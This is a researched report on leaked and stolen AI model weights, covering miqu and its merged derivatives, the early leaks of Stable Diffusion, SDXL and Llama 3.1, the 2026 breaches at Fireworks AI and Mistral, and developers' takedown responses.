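A stacked model contains no information that the original lacked. If it performs better, it must be because it uses more computation on each token or because the rearrangement happens to change its behavior in a useful way.

There is decent evidence that repeating layers can help other models. Ng tried 3,241 arrangements of Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that also has 80 layers, and scored each on hard arithmetic and on EQ-Bench. The best arrangement repeated only seven layers near the middle. Repeating those layers in a fine-tune of the model improved its scores on five of six tests that Ng had not used in the search, and raised its average by 2.6%, from about 43.6 points to 44.75. The largest gain was on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, where the score rose by 18% in relative terms.

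The choice of layers mattered a great deal. Repeating a single layer almost always made the model worse, as did repeating the first few. Some arrangements made the model's output loop, and one produced pages of laughter and remarks about cowboys. Ng suspects that groups of neighbouring layers carry out one operation together, so repeating a whole group helps the model while repeating only part of one harms it.

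Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, often got a significant improvement by duplicating the initial layers once or twice, although this did damage in Ng's experiments. But they copied only the attention part of each layer, whereas Ng copied whole layers, so the two results can both be right.

Neither study tested miqu, and wolfram took the recipes from earlier merges, without any such search. The most useful direct comparison is a writing benchmark by a user called froggeric, with results on Hugging Face. It has 24 questions, and froggeric graded every answer by hand from 0 to 6. Some questions received two grades, so the highest possible total is 156. Half of the questions cover ordinary topics, and the rest cover sexual, violent or illegal ones that models often refuse. The table gives results from the version of 28 May 2024.

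| Model | Weights | Total | Ordinary topics | Restricted topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miqu | 70 billion | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| miqu-1-103b (5-bit) | 103 billion | 91 | 45 | 46 |
| miqu-1-120b | 120 billion | 91 | 41 | 50 |
| Miquliz v2.0 | 120 billion | 91 | 46 | 45 |
| Midnight Miqu v1.5 | 70 billion | 93 | 46 | 47 |

The bigger models had clearly higher totals, and froggeric called miqu-1-120b a huge improvement. It scored 17 points more than the original, all of them on restricted topics. The 103-billion-parameter version gained four points on ordinary topics and 13 on restricted ones. When a model refused, froggeric gave it more chances to answer, so refusals alone may not explain the difference, but much of the improvement seems to be that the bigger models complied more readily. froggeric also noticed this but could not explain it.

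These are one person's judgments, and froggeric knew which model had written each answer. They are fairly consistent, though. In three cases froggeric graded the same model at two quantization levels with the same prompt format, and the totals differed by at most two points.

More careful stacking did not help. BigWeave v16, a miqu merge whose maker considered how much each layer mattered, scored 86, below the plain recipes. froggeric also tried weakening attention in the repeated layers and got no better results.

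Other tests provide some support. A tester in *Performance*, who had benchmarked more than 80 models, reported that miqu-1-120b was the second, after ChatGPT, to pass every task that involved imitating a writing style. It was weaker at poems and tended to repeat itself. Infinimol AI, a German company, made another enlarged miqu, again without training. According to the company's *miiqu-105b-v1.0*, this model came eighth on EQ-Bench, ahead of the original miqu and Mistral Medium. That is probably the best sign of a gain outside fiction, because EQ-Bench is a fixed, automatically scored test. However, the company gives only ranks, so the margin may be tiny.

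The hobbyists' tests often gave conflicting results. *Performance* compared its results with wolfram's for the models both had tested and found no apparent correlation, although both rated Goliath and lzlv as good.

Stacking probably made miqu somewhat better at fiction, but there is little reason to think it helped much with anything else. The strongest argument against the extra size is that Midnight Miqu (last row of the table) has the same number of weights as miqu but scored higher than any of the enlarged versions.

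### Midnight Miqu

A hobbyist called sophosympatheia made Midnight Miqu. Version 1.0 merges miqu with Midnight Rose, sophosympatheia's earlier model for fiction, and a host's listing, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024), dates it to 29 February. According to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0 GPTQ32G*, sophosympatheia designed it for role-play and storytelling and had not tested it on anything else.

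The method, spherical interpolation or SLERP, is a variation on the weighted average. It treats each table of weights as an arrow, *A* in one model and *B* in the other, and moves a fraction *t* of the way from one to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

*W = [sin((1 − t)θ) · A + sin(tθ) · B] / sin θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the arrows. If *A* and *B* have length 1 and stand at right angles, their plain average has a length of only 0.71, while the halfway point on the arc still has length 1. The purpose is to keep the merged weights from shrinking. For closely related models the angle is small and the two methods give almost the same result.

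Merging miqu with a Llama 2 model was risky because miqu uses a different base for RoPE, the method that encodes word order. Its attention layers were trained with one set of rotation angles and Midnight Rose's with another, so a blend of the two may suit neither. A developer in *Results of testing* thought most such merges turned out badly unless they contained very little Llama 2. Midnight Miqu is a successful exception, although its card advises users to experiment with the position settings for long texts.

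Version 1.5, which *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) dates to 11 March, adds material from another model, Tess-70B, using DARE. This method takes the differences between each parent and a common base model, discards a random fraction *p* of them and multiplies the rest by *1 / (1 − p)*. With *p* = 0.5, half of the changes disappear and the others double, so the total stays about the same but the parents interfere with each other in fewer places. According to the card dchh88 copied in *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5*, the new version felt much like the old one.

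froggeric thought it fantastic, the first model in the tests that understood humour, though it often kept writing past the point where it should have stopped. Among mid-sized models it was froggeric's first choice.

Version 1.5 of Midnight Miqu, a merge made for storytellers, scored lower overall than the converted miqu on the harder tests that Hugging Face introduced for its leaderboard in 2024. It averaged 25.22, according to *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix*, compared with 28.82 for the converted miqu. It was better at following precise instructions (61.18 against 51.82) but worse at BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (38.54 against 43.81).

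Not all miqu derivatives improved on its writing. On froggeric's test, Miqu-70B-Alpaca-DPO and a merge called Miqu-MS each scored 70, four points below miqu itself.

Most people who used these derivatives seem to have wanted fiction or role-play. The model cards and hosting pages advertise these uses, and the hobbyists' tests mostly measure how well the models handle them. But wolfram thought miqu-1-120b suited tasks that needed precision, and recommended Miquliz for creative work. The user who nearly gave up ChatGPT used the larger model as a general assistant.

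### When open-weight models caught up

Some users did not need miqu even when it leaked. Mixtral 8x7B, available since December 2023, was faster and good enough for many purposes, and Code Llama 70B, released within days of the leak, was better at short programming tasks.

The next open model that may have matched miqu was Qwen1.5-72B, which Alibaba released in February 2024, a week or two after the leak. Infinimol lists Qwen's chat version first among the models that the enlarged miqu beat on EQ-Bench, just before the original miqu. If the list is in ranking order, Qwen was level with miqu or slightly ahead. This is weak evidence from a single test.

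For fiction, the turning point was two models from the Canadian company Cohere. Command R, with 35 billion weights, came out in March, and Command R+, with 104 billion, in early April. froggeric (2024), in *2024-04-16 update*, added both to the writing benchmark. By the end of May the benchmark also included three models released in April: Mixtral 8x22B, Meta's Llama 3 70B and WizardLM-2-8x22B, Microsoft researchers' fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B. froggeric also grouped the questions a second way, into storytelling and assistant tasks such as planning, medical knowledge and summaries.

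| Model | Released | Total | Storytelling | Assistant tasks | Context used, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miqu | Leaked January 2024 | 74 | 35 | 39 | 32,000 |
| Midnight Miqu v1.5 | March 2024 | 93 | 49 | 44 | 32,000 |
| Command R | March 2024 | 94 | 51 | 43 | 128,000 |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | 102 | 54 | 48 | 128,000 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | April 2024 | 79 | 40 | 39 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | April 2024 | 75 | 37 | 38 | 8,000 |
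| WizardLM-2-8x22B (4-bit) | April 2024 | 107 | 58 | 49 | 64,000 |

About six weeks after the leak, Command R scored 20 points higher than the leaked model with half as many weights. It also matched Midnight Miqu, which had come out the same month. Command R+ then passed every miqu derivative on the list.

Votes from a wider public suggest the same. Willison reported in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that on 9 April Command R+ ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena and was the highest-ranked open-weight model, ahead of one version of GPT-4. Miqu was not on the site, but Mistral Medium, which miqu resembled, had ranked behind GPT-4 in January.

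Llama 3 70B surpassed miqu in general ability, though froggeric found it disappointing as a writer and no better than miqu. It averaged 36.67 on Hugging Face's harder leaderboard, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, against miqu's 28.82. The newer Qwen2-72B led with 43.02. Miqu's score is for 152334H's conversion, so Mistral's own unquantized model might have done slightly better, but rounding to 5 bits is unlikely to account for the eight-point gap between miqu and Llama 3.

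| Use | First open-weight model to match miqu | Time after the leak | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | Code Llama 70B | A few days at most | One tester's score for miqu, on 164 problems |
| General questions, earliest date | Qwen1.5-72B | 1 to 2 weeks | A list of EQ-Bench results without scores |
| General questions, latest date | Llama 3 70B | Just under 3 months | Clear lead on six harder tests |
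| Fiction | Command R | About 6 weeks | One grader, but a large difference |
| Fiction, compared with miqu's best derivatives | Command R or Command R+ | 6 to 10 weeks | One grader, supported by other users' comments |

Open models therefore matched miqu in less than three months for every use that anyone measured, compared with 3 to 17 months for NovelAI's model. The main reason is probably that Meta, Alibaba, Cohere and Mistral itself were competing in general language models, spending heavily on them and publishing the weights, while volunteers had to produce the open alternatives to NovelAI's model. The leak is unlikely to have helped these companies catch up, since companies that could train Llama 3 or Command R+ had little to learn from a compressed copy of an older model.

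### Why some people kept using it

Memory was one reason to stay with miqu. At a little over 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 37.5 GB and fits on two 24 GB gaming cards. Command R+ at the same precision would need about 57 GB, and the Mixtral 8x22B models are even larger. On froggeric's 96 GB Mac, Command R+ ran at fewer than four tokens a second, and the better version of WizardLM-2 could not run with more than 8,000 tokens of context. Almost everyone who could run miqu could also run Command R, but it scored about the same as Midnight Miqu, so people already using Midnight Miqu would have gained little by switching.

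Llama 3 70B fitted on the same hardware, but at first it could handle only 8,000 tokens. This seriously limited its use for long stories and role-play, because the model loses track of earlier chapters once they no longer fit. A tester in *Performance* found Miquliz still coherent at 17,000 tokens.

Taste also affected which models people preferred. froggeric complained that Mixtral 8x22B's stories were rushed and often ended with a condescending moral, and that Llama 3 used too many stock phrases and looked for excuses not to answer. Someone who writes fiction every day may reasonably prefer a weaker model with a better style. In froggeric's discussion thread, one fan of Goliath used it to begin grim fantasy stories and then had Command R+ improve them, which was easy because both models ran at home.

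wolfram, by contrast, had soon begun sending people elsewhere. The page for miqu-1-103b credits Mistral as the source of the model and urges readers to use the company's newer and better official ones.

The download counts that remain are small. 152334H's conversion had 354 downloads a month in April 2025, and *miqu-1-120b* had 57 in March 2025. A listing by Shinoji Research showed 139 for Senku in May 2026, apparently also for a single month. These counts miss most of the quantized copies, which other people host and home users are more likely to download. sophosympatheia's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* had 159 likes by late 2024. In August 2026, more than two years after better open-weight models had appeared, at least one company, Puter, was still renting it to programmers for role-play and creative writing.

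## Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1: leaks shortly before a planned release

Neither Anlatan nor Mistral had announced any plan to publish the weights that leaked. The developers of Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 were already preparing to publish theirs, so the leaks could change only when people got the models and on what terms. These cases therefore show the effect of early access alone. The lead time someone could gain from each leak was at most the time between the leak and the official release.

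| Model | Leak | Route | Official release | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | About 17 August 2022 | Probably an approved researcher, then 4chan | 22 August 2022 | About 5 days |
| SDXL 0.9 | 7 July 2023 or earlier | Probably a researcher or tester, then torrent sites | 9 July (0.9 opened to all); 26 July (SDXL 1.0) | At least 2 days; at least 19 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024, US time | A Hugging Face repository and 4chan | 23 July 2024 | About 1 day |

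Llama 3.1 405B was a frontier model, and it is included here only because it leaked shortly before its planned release. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models tracked when it came out, with the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### How the three models got out

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages. On 10 August 2022 it offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers, according to ActuIA, a French news site. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised a public release "soon". The researchers' licence is preserved in the code history, where *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) changed it on publication. It allowed only research and forbade recipients to pass the weights on, but someone did so anyway. The leak most likely came from a researcher, because the company's more than 10,000 beta testers apparently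 used the model on Stability AI's servers and never had the files.

The date of the leak is less certain than its route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the weights' appearance on 4chan to 17 August, but cites only one article, from TechCrunch. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, put the leak a few days before 22 August, which is consistent with that date. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts it 12 days after the first hosted release. Counting from 10 August gives 22 August, when the weights were already becoming public. Solaiman may have counted from the start of the beta test, if that was around 5 August, or may have confused the leak with the release.

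The leaked file was presumably version 1.3 or earlier, the versions that researchers had. The public got version 1.4, which was only slightly different. Based on the step counts in Esser's notes, version 1.3 was trained for about 1.14 million steps and version 1.4 for about 1.17 million.

SDXL leaked in a similar way a year later. Stability AI offered version 0.9 for non-commercial research, asked applicants to use an academic email address, and planned to release version 1.0 in mid-July 2023. Some testers and community creators also had early access. In a running guide first posted on 7 July, Civitai (2023) noted that the model was already on torrent sites. The leak may have happened a few days earlier, so both head starts in the table are minimums.

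On 9 July Stability AI let anyone download SDXL 0.9, without an announcement. By 11 July it required applications again but accepted all of them. Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, eight days later than Civitai had expected.

Llama 3.1 is the least documented of the three leaks. A release-day newsletter, GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, reports that someone "accidentally" exposed the model in a Hugging Face repository and that it circulated on 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gives a similar account and suggests that the repository's owner failed to make it private in time, but neither source names the owner. NewBeeNLP places the leak in the early morning of 23 July, probably Chinese time, when it was still 22 July in the United States. The licence text on Hugging Face confirms that the official release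 date was 23 July.

The reported file sizes support these accounts. GenAI360 gives almost 820 GB and NewBeeNLP about 764 GB, but the two figures match if NewBeeNLP counted a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes instead of a billion. A model with 405 billion weights should take about 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the file was about the right size for a complete, unquantized copy, although that does not prove it was genuine.

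### Tools and early users

Developers did not need the leaks to start building tools. When Stable Diffusion leaked, its code was already public and approved researchers had had access to the weights for a week. The well-documented burst of new tools came after the official release, and *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) described it on 29 August. Some of those tools may have begun on a leaked copy, but there is no good record of any from the five days before the release. Companies also had a reason to wait, because the researchers' licence ruled out products and the public one allowed them.

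The timing was similar for SDXL. Civitai's guide records an official workflow for ComfyUI, a program for running image models, on 10 July, one day after Stability AI opened the downloads. Civitai had a copy on its site but kept it closed until Stability AI gave permission. Hobbyists who ignored the licence could begin training LoRAs early, but they probably had to redo some of that work for version 1.0, which would have reduced the value of their 19-day head start.

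A day was barely enough to download Llama 3.1, since 820 GB takes about 18 hours at 100 megabits per second. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model needs about 200 GB of memory, or nine gaming cards with 24 GB each, and somebody would first have had to quantize it. A well-equipped laboratory could have started testing a few hours early, but there is no sign that anyone gained from this.

### Celebrity deepfakes

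The most serious complaint about the Stable Diffusion leak concerns deepfakes. According to the AI Incident Database, 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. ActuIA also reports this, possibly based on the same article. Neither source gives the number of pictures or separates those made before the 22 August release from those made after, so the amount of misuse before the release is unknown.

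The leaked version was slightly easier to misuse. The official package added a filter for explicit pictures and an invisible watermark that marked images as machine-generated. But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as easy to adjust, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) points out that anyone who had downloaded the model could trivially disable it. A 4chan user who waited five days could therefore have made the same pictures. The people shown in pictures made during those five days were still harmed, and some pictures may have spread before the developers or the press were paying much attention.

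Kamachee and colleagues write that early misuse mostly involved celebrities. Wider harm depended on later tools. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released in September 2022, let users teach a model a person's appearance from three to five photos, so they could target classmates, coworkers and anyone else with a few pictures online. DreamBooth came out after the leak's head start had ended, and it works just as well with officially released weights.

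Kamachee and colleagues trace the misuse mainly to Stability AI's decisions. The company trained the model on web images that included pornography and child sexual abuse material, then published the weights without effective safeguards. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model on its own servers, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make intimate images of particular people. The contrast is good evidence that access to the weights matters, but it is weak evidence about the leak's effect, because the leak gave people that access only five days before Stability AI did.

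### Control of the launch

Stability AI lost some control over the launches of both Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9. Casper and colleagues write that the company planned to give Stable Diffusion only to people who signed up and explained why they wanted it, and that this "mattered very little" once the weights had leaked. The sign-up would probably have stopped limiting access soon anyway, because the new licence let anyone who received the weights redistribute them from the first day, as long as they passed on its restrictions on harmful use.

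The leak also meant that if the company had found a serious problem on 20 August, delaying the release would no longer have kept the model private. Solaiman uses the case to argue that developers who release a model in stages need to prevent leaks between the stages. The argument is sound, but this leak cut at most the last five days from a 12-day research stage, and Solaiman thinks substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes weeks or longer. OpenAI had spread the release of its GPT-2 language model over nine months in 2019, and a leak of the largest version in the first month would have taken away far more time.

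The sequence of events suggests that the leak changed SDXL's launch. Stability AI opened the downloads within days of the leak, which made its restrictions nearly pointless. Civitai gives no reason for the change, and the partial reversal two days later could mean that it was a mistake. Stability AI still asked for leaked SDXL files to be removed from a user's page. A Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, passed on the request in *Legal issue(s)*, and the user deleted the files.

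Civitai also warned that malicious files were circulating under SDXL's name. It told users that genuine copies would use only the safetensors format, which stores weights without executable code, and advised them not to open suspicious files in the older checkpoint format. An early leak makes this fraud easier because people are looking for a model that has no official public download yet.

Meta mainly lost the chance to announce Llama 3.1 first. According to NewBeeNLP, benchmark results that circulated with the leak put the model ahead of GPT-4o on some tests and behind it on others. Readers would have learned much the same from Meta a day later.

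### Stable Diffusion 1.5: leak or release?

In October 2022, two of the organisations behind Stable Diffusion disagreed about whether a leak had happened. Runway, a company that makes AI tools for creative work, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face employee julien-c announced the request in a public thread, *Legal issue(s)*, and asked both companies to explain themselves there. Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had made, so it put a warning on the page and left the model online for the time being.

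Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, credited the model to Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the German university LMU Munich, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the case.

Much of the public evidence favours Runway. In August Stability AI had itself written that Esser and Rombach led the work, with support from its own team and others. The copyright line in the licence that Esser added to the code names Rombach, Esser and "contributors", but not Stability AI. But Stability AI had paid for the computing and made the name Stable Diffusion famous. A private agreement could also have required Runway to wait, though neither company published one. The withdrawal suggests that Stability AI's claim was weak, but the company may also have wanted to end the bad publicity,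 since most people in the thread were criticising it.

One participant argued that the licence allowed the release of version 1.5, because that version continued the training of version 1.2 and was therefore a derivative, which the licence lets people distribute. The participant also claimed that everyone had rights to NovelAI's leaked model, since it too descended from Stable Diffusion. The second claim does not follow, because the licence does not oblige anyone to publish a derivative, and it lets the maker set different terms for their own changes, provided that the restrictions on harmful use remain. Runway could use the licence to defend its own release, but the licence did not permit an intruder to publish Anlatan's work.

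Whether version 1.5 leaked depends on who counts as its developer. If Runway was one of the developers and had not promised to wait, this was an ordinary release that a partner disliked. If only Stability AI had the right to release it, it was a leak, at least until the company dropped its objection. Brooks (2023) testified to the US Senate on behalf of Stability AI that the company had taken over "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022, which implies that others had shared in the development before then.

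The head start cannot be calculated because Stability AI had not given a firm date for version 1.5. The company may have wanted time to make the model safer, as participants in the thread suspected. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that version 2.0, released in November, made celebrity and explicit pictures harder to produce. If Stability AI had kept version 1.5 back, many of the people who built on it would probably have stayed with version 1.4, which was already public and had no such restrictions built into its weights.

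## Fireworks AI and Mistral, 2026: thefts without known publication of weights

Each of the leaks described so far put a working model on public sites. In 2026 intruders broke into two AI companies, Fireworks AI and Mistral, but there is no public sign that they released weights from either. The Fireworks intruders gained access to some weights. At Mistral, the known losses are source code and training data.

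Fireworks runs open-weight AI models on its own servers, so customers don't need to buy hardware. It also trains and hosts custom models. In its July announcement of a $1.5 billion funding round, Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify among the companies that use it for custom models.

### Two intrusions in October

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model. Some customers had stored API keys, which work like passwords between programs, in those settings. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) sets out what the company disclosed and when. At first Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or traffic. It has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

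The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an attacker went through it to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day. It had seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

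### The "incomplete" weights

Fireworks published a fuller notice on 9 November, with findings from the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had accessed the names and descriptions of items that customers stored with Fireworks, and billing details such as addresses, invoices and balances. Fireworks does not store card numbers. For a limited set of accounts, the breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", in words quoted by Claims Journal. David and 杨 both describe the incomplete models as weights.

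None of these accounts identifies the models or their owners, or gives the number of files. The word "incomplete" could mean that training had not finished. A checkpoint from halfway through a fine-tuning run is a working model, and it may be nearly as good as the final one. "Incomplete" could also mean that the intruder reached only some of a large model's files. If a model with 80 layers is split evenly into 30 files and three are missing, about eight layers are gone and the model will not run without repair. A thief might be able to repair a fine-tune of an open-weight model by filling the gaps with layers from its parent, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. 杨's Chinese wording means "unfinished", which fits the first reading, but it is a translation of Fireworks' English.

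Whether the intruder copied the weights is also uncertain. David and 杨 both write that Fireworks reported access to the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists account details, billing information and secrets as stolen but does not mention weights. Theft is likely, since someone who can open a file can usually copy it.

Neither the customers' notices nor the November press coverage mentions the weights being published. This is weaker evidence against publication than it would be for a famous model. Users needed several days to trace even miqu, and an unfinished, unlabeled customer-service model could sit on a file-sharing site for months before anyone connected it with Fireworks.

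Fireworks may also find more losses. Its investigation was still under way in November, and its early estimates had been too low. On 2 November it told one customer, the workspace company Notion, that the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Four days later it warned that the attackers might have accessed real customer data too.

### Why a hosting company is exposed

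A break-in at a hosting company can put many customers' models at risk, while one at a model developer usually threatens that developer's own models. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. It needs a customer's weights to run a custom model and a dataset to train one. It may also need keys to the customer's own storage, which an intruder can use to enter the customer's systems.

A host can reduce the risk by deleting each prompt and answer once it has handled the request, a policy called zero data retention. According to 杨, Fireworks applies this by default to its main service for running models and found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked. But a host has to keep a custom model for as long as the customer wants to use it. According to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place*, Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, said that the company's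 account-wide zero-retention setting is off by default and does not erase files that customers uploaded earlier for batch jobs. Customers have to delete those files themselves. Switching the setting on also blocks any job that needs storage.

Custom models can be very quick to steal. The add-on file behind Senku, the miqu fine-tune, would take up roughly 0.8 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Copying it would take about a minute at 100 megabits per second, while copying all of miqu at 16 bits would take three hours. If customers use LoRA on open-weight models, a thief needs only the small add-on files, because the base models are free to download.

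### Data losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion

Three customers have issued notices about incidents they trace to Fireworks: Uber, Notion and Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. None of them has reported losing weights.

| Customer | What the attacker reached first | Further effects | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks | None reported | Not mentioned |
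| Cursor | Records of coding sessions in storage shared with Fireworks | Archived source code, support emails and a tampered extension | Not mentioned |
| Notion | Chat transcripts from under 1% of workspaces | None reported | Not mentioned |

An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials at Uber on 7 October, two days before Fireworks' warning arrived, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

Cursor had the most complicated losses. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker found a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied session records, mostly from 2025. A few of these records contained customers' credentials, which Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's business tools, and from there into archived code and support data. On 29 October the attacker placed a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's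 programming assistant, where Cursor's users would download it. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 people.

Notion lost transcripts that it had sent to Fireworks for a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the vast majority of the affected workspaces' chats were unlabelled, and only what people had typed could tie them to a person or company. Notion also used Fireworks to run open-weight models, but a thief would have gained nothing by copying those, since anyone can download them.

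The absence of weights from the other two notices is weaker evidence that none were taken. Uber reported its breach to state attorneys general, but state breach laws mainly cover personal information, so a company that lost a custom model may have no duty to tell the public. Cursor describes Fireworks as a vendor for both training and running models, so some of Cursor's own weights may have been there. Cursor does not list models as either lost or unaffected. The owners of the incomplete weights could therefore include one of these three companies or none of them. David also points out that nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

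### Why stolen access can be worth more than weights

According to Greig, Fireworks attributed the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group and linked it to a wave of "LLMjacking", the theft and resale of access to language models. The company did not say who was behind the second intrusion.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) appeared a week before Fireworks' longer notice and draws on cases that the company's Mandiant security business had handled. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, summarises the method:

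1. Criminals obtain an API key or a login token for a company's cloud account.
2. They use it to gain wider permissions and look for more keys.
3. They connect the account to a gateway, or "LLM Mixer", which pools access from several sources and passes on requests from paying users.
4. The victim gets the bill.

Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the resale to others. Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some organisations were charged $1 million in total before they cut off access. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports that criminals were selling "unlimited" access for $60 while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million. The rate in the headline is about 17 requests per second.

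The criminals earn much less than the victim loses. At $60 per customer, a gateway would need almost 1,700 customers to take in $100,000. If it sold access at a tenth of the official price (a hypothetical figure), $100,000 of use would bring in $10,000. That is still a lot of money for a day's work, and neither the seller nor the buyer needs any hardware.

A below-frontier weight file is harder to sell. The buyer needs suitable computers and has to trust that the file is genuine. A sensible buyer will pay no more than the cost of getting an equally good model some other way. If an open-weight model is just as good, that cost is close to zero. For a custom fine-tune, it is the cost of collecting similar data and repeating the training, which might be high for a direct competitor but is low for almost everyone else. A legitimate company that bought the file would also risk a lawsuit.

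Weights do have one advantage over keys for a thief, because the owner cannot revoke them. A stolen key stops working as soon as the victim revokes it, so resellers have to use it quickly. For a frontier model, this advantage could easily matter more than everything else, because a foreign government or a rival laboratory might pay a great deal for a copy that works indefinitely. At Fireworks, the keys were probably more valuable to a thief than the unfinished models stored beside them.

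Most of the evidence on motive concerns the first breach, and a group looking for keys could still take weights because they were available. Fireworks has not disclosed the purpose of the unauthorised job on 24 October.

### Mistral's stolen code

In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories, according to *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The repositories contained proprietary source code and training data. TeamPCP threatened to publish them if nobody bought them.

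Mistral confirmed a breach and linked it to a contaminated software development kit, a package of code that programmers use to build on a product or service. The company said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. It is unclear whether TeamPCP found a buyer or carried out its threat.

The OECD entry does not list weights among the stolen files, but it is a short AI-generated summary and can't settle the question alone. There is other reason to doubt that the group had weights, since developers rarely keep them in code repositories and Mistral's statement about its core systems suggests that the intruders did not get much further than the repositories. But NovelAI's first announcement also mentioned only source code, even though its weights had leaked too.

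If TeamPCP had only code and data, publishing them would have given the public training code but no weights, the reverse of Mistral's earlier leak through a customer. Hobbyists could do little with the code, because training a comparable model takes far more computing power than they have. Another AI company might learn from it how Mistral prepares its data or keeps a long training run stable. The damage would have been mostly commercial, and a private sale could cause it without any publication.

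### Nothing for others to build on

A stolen model that stays private can still help whoever holds it. A competitor could run it, study what another company had trained it to do, or use its answers to train another model. If the model had memorised parts of a confidential dataset, the thief might also recover some of that text.

But no community can form around a stolen model that the thief keeps secret. The derivatives of NovelAI's model and miqu depended on many people having the same files and sharing their work. The thief gets none of this unpaid work and has to find any faults in the model without outside help.

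Thieves who want to sell stolen files privately also have a reason not to publish them. Nobody will pay for a file that is already on a torrent site, and the publicity may help investigators. A threat to publish, like TeamPCP's, loses its leverage once the group carries it out.

The weights could still leak later, but a later leak would matter less. A stolen model that is only about a month ahead of open-weight models will have lost its lead by the time the thief has spent six weeks looking for a buyer. A custom model trained on data nobody else has could keep its lead for much longer, though one trained on a single company's support requests would have few users outside that company.

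## Takedowns, watermarks and official release: what developers did after the leaks

Anlatan asked websites to remove its leaked model, then published the same model itself almost two years later. Mistral left its leaked files online and said they carried a watermark, but did not explain how it worked.

### Anlatan's takedown notices

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets a copyright owner send a website a notice asking it to remove something a user has posted. A site that responds promptly generally avoids liability for the user's infringement, so most remove the material first and deal with any dispute later. Anlatan appears to have sent such notices to three companies in November 2022.

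| Date | Recipient | Target | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Google (two notices) | Notebooks on Google's Colab service that gave out leaked checkpoints | None |
| 22 November | Hugging Face | Unclear | Anything V3 was still online in 2026 |
| 30 November | GitHub | One repository and 23 copies of it | GitHub processed the notice |

Colab runs programs, called notebooks, on Google's computers. A notebook that loaded the leaked model let people use it without owning a suitable graphics card, so these notebooks were a sensible target for takedowns.

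The wording of the Google notices comes from the anonymous poster in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* whom other users dismissed as a spammer. The poster gave entry numbers in Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. The notices are probably genuine. One includes a complaint that Google's form would not accept a Colab address, which a forger would be unlikely to invent, and Anlatan was complaining to other sites that month. But Lumen does not check who sent a notice, and it says Google passes on copies whether or not it acts on them. The notices therefore don't show whether Google removed the notebooks.

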